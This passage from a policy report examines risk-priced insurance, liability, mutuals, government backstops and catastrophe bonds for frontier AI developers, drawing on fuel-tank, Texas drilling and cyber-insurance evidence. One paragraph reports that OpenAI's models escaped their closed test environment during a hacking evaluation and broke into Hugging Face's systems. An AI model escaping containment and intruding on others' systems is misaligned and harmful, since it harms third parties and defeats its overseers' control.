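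| Age of tank | Single-walled | Double-walled |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | $284–$339 | $185–$221 |
| 21–25 years | $1,100–$1,380 | $441–$509 |
| Over 35 years | $1,850 | $620 |

A past leak added 10% to 20% to the premium. These differences were large enough to affect an owner's decisions. A station that replaced three single-walled, 25-year-old tanks a year earlier than planned could save about $3,300 in premiums, while spending the money a year early would cost it roughly $2,700. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved over $5,300 in premiums across 30 years, after discounting the later savings. Neither step would have reduced an owner's fees in Illinois.

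Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules were forcing owners everywhere to upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998. They fell furthest in Michigan:

| | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Across about 26,000 sites, that meant about 3,200 fewer leaks in eight years. Cleaning up a leak cost $125,000 on average, so Michigan avoided about $400 million of damage.

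About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. Those in Michigan cut the number of tanks they used, while similar stations in Illinois did not, and they kept their number of old tanks from growing. The other half came from stations that closed. The share of stations that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak.

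The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200, which is still a large effect. Some owners may also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely to explain the result, because owners who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and buyers normally test a site before buying it.

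A bigger problem for anyone designing a levy is that Michigan changed several things at once. Owners began to pay according to risk, but they also paid more on average, and some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks. The study can't separate these effects. It also rests on one state's reform, and Yin and colleagues called for others to repeat it in the nine states that had since closed their own funds.

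### Texas oil and gas producers

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to obtain a bond or similar security, so that they could no longer escape clean-up costs by going bankrupt. From March 2002, the requirement took effect for each producer when it next renewed its yearly licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so similar firms came under the rule at different times of the year. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these differences in timing to estimate the rule's effects.

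Many small producers gave up. In a normal year about 10% of firms left the industry, but about 16% did so when the rule reached them. Among firms that had been producing since before 1997, almost all the extra departures were of smaller ones, as figures from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* show:

| Size of firm | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect |
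|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

After the rule took effect, the number of orphan wells (unsealed wells whose owner has gone) left by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Producers broke the state's rules about 23% less often. Violations of water-protection rules declined among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, and the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Output among the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5%, and larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production.

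The evidence on departures and output is strong because the rule took effect at different times for different firms. The evidence on orphan wells and violations is weaker because it mostly compares the years before the rule with the years after, and other things could have changed in between. Large firms provide a rough check, since they faced the same oil prices and their violations did not fall.

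However, Texas is a better test of making firms pay than of charging them according to their risk. According to the American Economic Association, insurers did consider a driller's safety record as well as its ability to cover environmental costs. But the size of a bond depends on how many wells a company has, as the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* explains, not on how carefully it runs them. Much of the improvement probably came from removing firms that had survived only because they could leave their clean-up costs to the public.

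Firms can also undo such gains by passing their obligations to weaker firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American wells with low revenue are especially likely to move to firms with low revenue, and that owners are less likely to seal a well once it has changed hands.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers a company's costs after an attack on its computers, such as lawsuits and ransom demands. It grew after California passed a law in 2002 that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their data, which led many of those people to sue. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save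 AI* that this never happened.

Cyber insurers lacked reliable data on attacks. Companies had to report thefts of personal information but could keep most other attacks quiet, and even good records went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to judge how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. A technical inspection would have revealed the gap, but inspections are expensive, and an insurer that insisted on them could lose customers to a less intrusive rival. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry,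 so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before.

Even insurers willing to demand better security did not always know which safeguards to require. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says that lawyers provided by insurers after an attack sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, in case someone suing the company obtains the record. This reduces the company's liability but makes the next attack harder to prevent. Finally, a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit a large share of an insurer's customers at once, so many insurers exclude the largest disasters or strictly limit their cover.

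Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult. Developers have little reason to publicize their failures, few insurers employ people who could audit a model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Most businesses also rely on models from the same few developers. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for crashes involving self-driving cars, which are visible and could become frequent enough for insurers to model. They are much less hopeful about harms such as an AI agent transferring money to the wrong account, or a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

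Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments regulate developers directly, by requiring them to report harms and to audit and test their systems. They accept that regulators would also struggle to choose the right safeguards, but argue that compulsory reporting would at least produce the missing data. The United States waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and they partly blame this delay on misplaced faith in insurers.

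Their evidence is the history of a market, with no comparison case like Illinois to show what would have happened otherwise. It is stronger evidence that premiums rarely rewarded good security than that insurance did nothing for security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account of the same history, crediting nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

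So far, the AI insurance market has developed much as Schwarcz and Wolff feared. Allen cites a report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Some specialist insurers cover AI liability, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says these insurers lack independent evaluations of the models, so their premiums reflect uncertainty rather than risk.

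### Trout's reply

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees that insurers will find it hard to price the risk of individual AI developers, but argues that insurers can still make the industry safer. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up and so has a stake in the question, but did the research before taking the job.

Trout first argues that cyber insurers have charged about the right amount overall. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it earns. Trout puts the normal target at 40% to 60%. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks spread around the world, the industry's ratio was only 32.4%. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then came back down. Trout attributes the surge to the pandemic, although Schwarcz and Wolff date the jump in ransomware claims from 2019, before the pandemic.

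These figures show that cyber insurance is profitable, partly because its policies exclude many catastrophes. Trout acknowledges that they provide little evidence about whether it rewards care. Suppose an insurer expects $10,000 of claims from a careful customer and $90,000 from a careless one, and charges each $100,000. The insurer meets its target loss ratio of 50%, but being careful doesn't lower either customer's premium.

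An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that lacks particular safeguards. According to Trout, cyber insurers now agree on requiring several, including multi-factor authentication, and they continuously scan customers' systems instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read.

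This is Trout's best argument, because the insurer only has to check whether a safeguard is present and working, not estimate how much it reduces the risk. Basic requirements might also prevent many breaches. In a 2025 IBM survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. The survey would be more persuasive if it also showed how many of the other companies lacked them.

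But making safeguards a condition of cover gives a company no reason to do more than the minimum, and it works only if the threat to withhold cover is believable. Public schemes may find it harder than private insurers to make that threat believable. The state tank funds required owners to meet federal technical standards, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states did not always use their power to limit payment. Owners and legislators had come to see payment as an entitlement, and refusing it would have left leaked fuel in the ground. After a disaster, a public AI fund would face a similar choice between enforcing its conditions and compensating victims. It would probably do better to charge developers more in advance for missing safeguards than to threaten not to pay.

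Trout's third point is that even crude premiums restrain activity, which would help because competition is pushing developers to release too much too quickly.

That is true as far as it goes, but a charge on size also rewards the wrong decisions. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of revenue and causes $50 million of expected harm a year. A charge of 50 basis points on revenue would cost it $50 million, and so would a perfectly scaled charge equal to its expected harm. The two charges would reward its choices very differently:

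| What the developer does | Fall in expected harm | Saving with a charge on revenue | Saving with a scaled charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $10 million on a safeguard | $25 million | Nothing | $25 million |
| Closes a risky service with $1 billion of revenue | $20 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Closes a harmless service with $1 billion of revenue | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

The charge on revenue gives the developer no reason to buy the safeguard, and it rewards closing the harmless service as much as closing the risky one. It also misses dangerous activities that bring in no revenue, such as using powerful models only internally.

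Trout suggests that crude pricing would still encourage the industry as a whole to show that its technology is safe. If the safeguard reduced the industry's losses, insurers could eventually lower everyone's rate, but the developer that bought the safeguard would share the saving with its rivals, as under any flat charge. A developer with half the market would still save $12.5 million after spending $10 million, so crude pricing might encourage care in an industry that one or two firms dominate.

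Direct regulation also has weaknesses. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small owners of fuel tanks can escape fines through bankruptcy and ignore safety mandates, and that insurance can succeed where fines and mandates fail. Frontier AI developers would find evasion harder, because a regulator could watch a handful of developers far more closely than thousands of filling stations.

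A public levy would also avoid one of the problems Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because a government assessor has no customers to lose to a less intrusive rival. The assessor can also require developers to hand over information, but would still have to find out which safeguards work.

### When scaled charges work

Scaled charges seem to work best when an assessor can see the safeguards, losses are frequent, and there are many similar firms to compare. Fuel tanks met all three conditions. Car insurance does too, and Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became about 30% safer under monitoring. But they had volunteered, so drivers forced to accept it might respond less.

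Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. An assessor can check whether a developer restricts access to its models or tests them before release, but it is much harder to tell how a model will behave in untested situations. Engineers also knew why tanks leaked and that a second wall would help, and steel rusts in much the same way from decade to decade. Nobody has comparable evidence of how much a given AI safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and new models can make existing evidence outdated within months.

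Whether losses are frequent enough depends on the harm. AI systems already give customers wrong information and expose private data, and with compulsory reporting an assessor could gradually learn which developers have more of these incidents. There are no past AI catastrophes to learn from, however. Trout argues that insurers do most to reduce harm when the risks are catastrophic, and gives tank leaks as an example. But the Environmental Protection Agency estimated about 6,300 new leaks a year, and cleaning up a leak cost $125,000 on average. The Michigan study is therefore good evidence for charging according to common, moderate losses, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

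Frontier AI does not meet the third condition. Michigan had about 25,000 sites with fuel tanks in 1990, and more than 8,000 companies were producing oil or gas in Texas before the bond rule, most with yearly revenue below $251,000. Texas could lose hundreds of weak producers because others were ready to take over their wells. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they are too different for an assessor to learn much by comparing them. If a levy drove one out, the industry would become noticeably more concentrated.

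Having so few firms does make thorough inspection affordable. Trout reports that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million, and the nuclear insurers send engineers into every plant they cover. An AI assessor could spend months examining each developer, which no insurer could do for every filling station in Michigan. Its scores would still depend on the inspectors' judgement, as they do for reactors.

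## Choosing a design for AI: fund, shared liability, compulsory cover or bond

Proposals for frontier developers differ mainly in who pays and when. If a disaster bankrupts one developer, its rivals could pay for the damage, or each developer could buy insurance every year. The government could guarantee the largest losses, or investors could take on the risk. A developer's risk score could affect what it pays under any of these schemes, but most of the schemes pay victims only if a court finds a developer liable.

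### Why private insurance falls short

Many existing business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may already owe money for AI losses they never priced. Insurers are now trying to remove this "silent cover". Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions with state regulators, mostly using three standard templates that became available in January 2026. W.R. Berkley's wording bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover merely because someone suing it alleged that AI was used. Filing an exclusion does not commit an insurer to using it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

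The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, Allen counts 90 exclusions, 13 with full cover and 9 with limited cover. This count slightly overstates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given risk.

Developers can buy little insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, from its own funds to settle copyright claims. Specialist insurers offer other businesses at most $25 million to $50 million each. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. The market would probably fail for cover much above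 $500 million.

Insurers also fear that one flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

Some experts expect the gap to close. Allen cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. These forecasts are plausible for everyday failures, such as a chatbot that gives a customer false information. But even Trout and colleagues expect that the worst risks will require new institutions, possibly including a mutual, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees.

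### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier developers would pay whatever damages the responsible firm could not. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Friedman models the proposal on state insurance guaranty associations, which collect money from surviving insurers to pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers.

Guaranty associations generally divide costs according to how much business each insurer does. Friedman would divide them among developers according to riskiness. Friedman compares the formula to the FDIC's, but the FDIC charges banks every quarter, whereas developers would owe nothing until a disaster happened. Friedman's outline does not specify who would calculate the risk scores.

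Suppose developer A, worth $100 billion, causes $400 billion of damage. A pays what it can and goes bankrupt, leaving four rivals to divide the other $300 billion:

| Rival | Risk score | Payment | Payment if C had halved its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | $120 billion | $141 billion |
| C | 30 | $90 billion | $53 billion |
| D | 20 | $60 billion | $71 billion |
| E | 10 | $30 billion | $35 billion |

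If A has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing this disaster each year, the lower score is worth about $37 million a year to C. Halving A's risk would also reduce its rivals' expected payments by a total of $150 million a year, three times what A would save.

Friedman hopes that developers would therefore police one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. Developers might also set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for clients. The insurer could offer more cover to members that met higher safety standards.

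The nuclear industry shows that peer pressure can work, but reactor operators let one another's staff into their plants and rarely competed for customers. AI developers would have to show unreleased models to their closest competitors. Shared liability would give a developer a reason to inspect its competitors, but no right to do so, and the developer might also exaggerate their dangers to slow them down.

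To limit moral hazard, Friedman suggests an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible firm has used up its ability to pay. That firm would then have as much to lose as under ordinary liability law. However, Friedman concedes that bankrupting a developer could be dangerous. The firm might be close to an important safety advance, or a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor might acquire its staff and technology.

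Rivals could instead start paying once damages pass a fixed sum or a percentage of what the responsible firm can afford, or an official could decide. If rivals began paying once A had lost half its worth, A's expected loss from the disaster would fall from $100 million a year to $50 million. Friedman would restore some of A's incentive to prevent the disaster by treating the rivals' payments as loans that A must repay, and by restricting A's access to government grants and legal protections.

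Friedman also answers that the cost of any remaining moral hazard would fall on rivals, who could do something about it, instead of on the public. But rivals can pay only as much as they have. If E were worth $20 billion, its $30 billion bill would bankrupt it, even though it was the safest of the four and had no part in the disaster. A cap like the one on reactor operators' payments would protect E but leave victims with less.

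The bill would also be hard to collect. In the example, each percentage point of the bill is worth $3 billion. Nuclear suppliers fought the Department of Energy's formula for years when the whole industry's possible bill was about $150 million. Developers would have far more reason to challenge their scores, and they would do so while victims waited for the money.

### Compulsory cover and a mutual

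A compulsory insurance scheme would charge developers every year, before any disaster. Trout proposed in 2024 that developers should be strictly liable for harm from "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the threat involved or the people and infrastructure affected. Developers would have to insure this liability, which would be capped, and victims could claim only against them.

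Trout's 2025 version would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy cover, of about $2 billion or more each. Insurers would need a strong financial rating and could not exclude the named catastrophes, which might include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, because it would not be independent enough to restrain its owner.

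Trout contrasts this with requiring many developers and business users to carry about $100 million of cover against many kinds of harm. Several insurers would probably sell such policies, but they would mostly set prices by waiting for claims, and they can't learn about catastrophes that way. If the law allowed captives, the largest developers would insure themselves.

The larger requirement would exceed what ordinary insurers will sell, so the industry would need a dedicated insurer. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to force insurance companies into a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares risks ordinary insurers refuse. A mutual should be cheaper because it returns surpluses to its members. Developers could also lend it engineers to help it assess the risk of companies that understand their models better than outsiders do. Trout would base members'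 premiums on both their risk and their level of activity.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani renewed the case for a mutual in September 2026, arguing that it would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research because developers' own money would be at stake. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems and could benefit from a larger market. The nuclear industry's mutual, which uses inspectors' ratings to set premiums, is a reasonable precedent for their proposal.

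A mutual with five members could not spread losses widely. If annual premiums were 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, each member would pay $120 million to $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. One full claim would use up two to three years of premiums from all five. The mutual would therefore need substantial starting capital, reinsurance (insurance that an insurer buys for itself) or the power to bill members after a loss, which the nuclear mutual has.

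A $2 billion policy would pay only 0.5% of the $400 billion loss in the example, so its main value would come from inspections and premiums that made the loss less likely. Trout doubts that financial requirements alone would change much, and suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is only an intuition, but it suggests that the insurer's power to impose conditions would matter more than the size of the policy.

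If cover were compulsory, a mutual could stop a developer from operating by refusing to insure it. However, Trout notes that insurers' exemption from much of federal antitrust law does not extend to overt boycotts, so a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. It would need clear, defensible standards, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that anyone knows which standards work.

Pricing each developer's risk is difficult. Trout concedes that insurance also does little about harms that courts cannot easily trace to a responsible party, and that successful private oversight might discourage the government from developing its own expertise.

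### Government guarantees

Neither a mutual nor ordinary insurers could pay for a $400 billion disaster, so some proposals add a government backstop. Stetler proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme events.

Allen prefers a structure closer to the Price-Anderson system for reactors. Private cover would pay first, then developers would contribute to an industry layer, and the federal government would pay the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool were $20 billion, a $50 billion disaster would divide as follows:

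| Layer | Payment |
|---|---|
| Private cover | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $20 billion |
| Federal government | $29.5 billion |

If five developers shared the pool equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times the maximum retrospective premium for a reactor. The American nuclear system keeps individual payments small by dividing the bill among 95 reactors. It also guarantees less public money than Allen's scheme would, because Congress has not committed to any set amount.

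Allen concedes that reactors are a limited analogy. Reactors are in known locations, and an accident happens in one place, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that have no common regulator. A law would therefore have to define which failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and who decides whether that threshold has been met. As a warning from cyber insurance, Allen cites a roughly $1.4 billion dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether a policy's war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya attack. They did not settle until January 2024.

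Allen would delay the backstop until a national database of AI incidents had shown which losses insurers cannot cover. The report also recommends licensing independent verifiers of AI systems. Its sponsor, Fathom, is a nonprofit that promotes such verification. The verifiers' assessments could help an insurer or a public agency score developers, though Allen does not propose using them to price the backstop.

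That omission matters because Allen argues that a backstop that never pays out would cost nothing. But a free guarantee can weaken incentives even if nobody uses it. If the $50 billion disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the government's share has an expected cost of $29.5 million a year, which is a taxpayer subsidy for developers' risk unless developers pay for it.

Trout suggests that the government could charge developers for this cover, with premiums scaled to their risk, for disasters that commercial insurers will not cover. Of the AI proposals here, this comes closest to the FDIC's system, because the public body would both set the rate and collect the money before a loss. Trout would spend some of the money on safety work and other preparations. The charge could even apply to the risk of human extinction. Nobody could make a claim afterwards, but the charge would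 still work as a tax on danger. Trout admits that the government does not yet have a reliable way to set the price.

A public fund that charged every developer the same rate would be simpler, but Trout argues that such funds create the worst moral hazard. One example is the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout considers a flat-rate fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

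### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside both the AI and insurance industries. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Reti and Weil, proposes that each developer set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds to investors such as hedge funds. The entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined AI disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards compensation.

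The coupon has to exceed the average yearly loss because investors want a reward for taking on an uncertain risk:

**coupon rate = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss**

The article assumes an expected loss of 2% of the bond's value each year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The article suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if governments made the bonds compulsory.

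A Catastrophic Risk Index would score each developer's safety, and a better score would mean a lower coupon. An industry consortium or standards body could compile the index from audits and from tests by organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities. For a developer with $100 million of bonds, a 14% coupon would cost $4 million a year more than a 10% coupon. That is a weak incentive for companies that, according to the article, already spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance.

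The main strength of bonds is that the money is already there when a disaster happens, so victims don't have to rely on a bankrupt developer or its reluctant rivals to pay. But someone must decide when to release it. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Releasing it after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might not match the actual harm. The article suggests setting the money aside when such an event occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability.

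AI Frontiers also acknowledges that an AI disaster would probably make AI companies' shares fall. Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because storms have little to do with the stock market. AI bonds would lose money when many investors' other holdings were also falling, so buyers might demand a higher coupon or bet against technology shares to protect themselves.

An environmental-style bond for closing down a bankrupt developer safely could accompany any of these schemes.

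### The need for a liable developer

Most of these designs depend on liability law. If a court decided that developer A was not responsible for the $400 billion disaster, its liability insurer would owe nothing and its rivals would have no unpaid damages to share. Friedman acknowledges that shared liability would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

Weak liability also distorts the price of insurance, because a liability insurer considers the chance of losing in court as well as the chance of a disaster. Suppose a $2 billion policy covers a disaster that has a one-in-100 chance of happening each year. If the developer were always held liable, the insurer would expect to pay $20 million a year in claims. If victims won only one case in four, it would expect to pay $5 million. The developer could then lower its premium by hiring better lawyers instead of making its models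 safer.

A mutual might even prefer low safety standards. In negligence cases, victims generally have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge this by the industry's usual standards. Trout points out that an insurer covering a whole industry could therefore reduce claims by keeping those standards low. This is one reason Trout favours strict liability, under which industry standards would not affect whether a developer had to pay.

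In the United States, ordinary tort law, which covers wrongful harm, still governs most of these questions. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls it inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some ways harmful. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability with qualifications, but argues that public bodies or neutral experts also need the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

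In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but Allen reports that OpenAI had not agreed. Current law gives a company in this position no simple way to get compensation, even when everyone knows whose model broke in.

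Campaigners and legislators are trying to move the law in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Developers could not argue in their defence that the AI had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The institute's second model bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

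Other bills would reduce liability for AI companies that pass an independent check. Under an Ohio bill, which was still in committee in August 2026, courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for the risks the check covered. Victims could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden important risks. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough. Such a law might encourage developers to accept inspection, but it would leave a liability insurer or Friedman's pool with fewer claims to pay.

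Connecticut has enacted a milder version, a pilot scheme that will give verification a defined weight as evidence in civil cases from July 2027. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier, who would assess them every six months with access to unredacted material. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could block some of the state proposals. Congress does not appear to have enacted a liability rule for frontier AI by early December 2026, although the Trump administration favours using liability to enforce safety.

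The European Union has not settled the matter either. It withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, though its revised product liability rules now cover software and AI systems.

A public levy could avoid part of this problem. The FDIC repays depositors without proving that a bank's managers were negligent, and it charges banks whether or not anyone sues them. An AI fund could similarly charge developers each year and compensate victims under its own rules. It would still have to decide which losses an AI model had caused, but not whether the developer had been careless.

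### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who pays, and when | Who sets the score | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | Rivals, after a disaster | Undecided | Potentially hundreds of billions, if rivals can pay |
| Compulsory cover | Each developer, every year | A mutual or insurers' pool | About $2 billion per developer |
| Layers with a free backstop | Developers and insurers, then taxpayers | Insurers, for the private layer | Tens of billions, plus public money |
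| Government cover at a risk-based price | Each developer, every year | The government | Whatever the government promises |
| Catastrophe bonds | Each developer pays investors every year | An independent index | $350 million to $500 million at first |

Yearly charges would give developers a clearer reason to become safer, because a better safety score would save them money immediately. Shared liability might create stronger pressure in theory, since the possible bills are so large, but executives could easily ignore a bill that may never arrive. A free backstop would give developers the least incentive to become safer, but it would get money to victims even if a disaster had bankrupted half the industry.

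Smaller developers would find compulsory cover the hardest to afford. A premium of $120 million to $200 million would take 24% to 40% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year, the threshold in New York's law, but less than 0.5% for one earning $50 billion. Trout suggests that if the requirement extended to smaller developers, the amount of cover could rise with their level of activity. Shared liability would cost a small developer nothing in most years, but another developer's mistake could bankrupt it.

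A combination would probably work better than any single design. Developers could buy as much compulsory cover as a mutual can realistically provide, owe a capped contribution after a larger disaster, and pay the government a yearly premium to guarantee the rest. Only the insurance and the government premium would need to depend on risk scores. The contribution after a disaster could depend on size alone, as it does for reactors, because a scoring error would cost a developer far more there than in a premium. If an error shifted one percentage point of a $300 billion loss onto the wrong developer, that developer would pay an extra $3 billion after a disaster, but only an extra $3 million a year in premiums if the yearly chance of the disaster were one in 1,000.

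## Scoring an AI developer

A regulator could fill in a scorecard for AI developers today, taking the entries for size from their financial accounts and the rest from tests, inspections and incident reports. But the entries that are easiest to verify are the least useful for judging danger.

### Compute, parameters, revenue and usage

Friedman suggests computing power, revenue and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) as inputs. These suit the exposure base better than the rate, as does usage.

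Legislators have relied most on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, and EU law presumes that a model above 10^25 poses a systemic risk. Developers usually keep the number secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan said that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent gains in capability, though compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

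One outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, revised his figures the next day in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. He halved his estimate of the hardware behind some Claude models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 chips to about 25,000, and lowered his estimate of their active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. Active parameters are those a model uses for each piece of text. Many models also have parameters that stay idle most of the time, so a regulator that charged by parameter count would have to decide which ones to include.

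A regulator could order developers to disclose these numbers, but the harder problem is that compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone misses capable models, and that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in as a result. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation more credible.

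A lower threshold would also go out of date. Nesov guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation, so a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would now need 10^26. Gains of that size every year would cancel a tenfold cut in the threshold in about two years.

Spending on compute is easier to verify than a count of operations because it appears in a company's accounts. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the researcher Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Unlike revenue, compute spending covers powerful models that a company uses only internally. But it also includes computing for safety research and for monitoring misuse, which a levy should not discourage.

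Detailed records could separate these uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the chip-hours, model, data and user for every computing job, and publish how much compute goes to each purpose. In one of their examples, research into new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute. They think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead. That figure comes from their analysis of a proposed system, not from a trial. If it is roughly right, errors in the base would matter little, since a 6% error changes the charge by only 6%.

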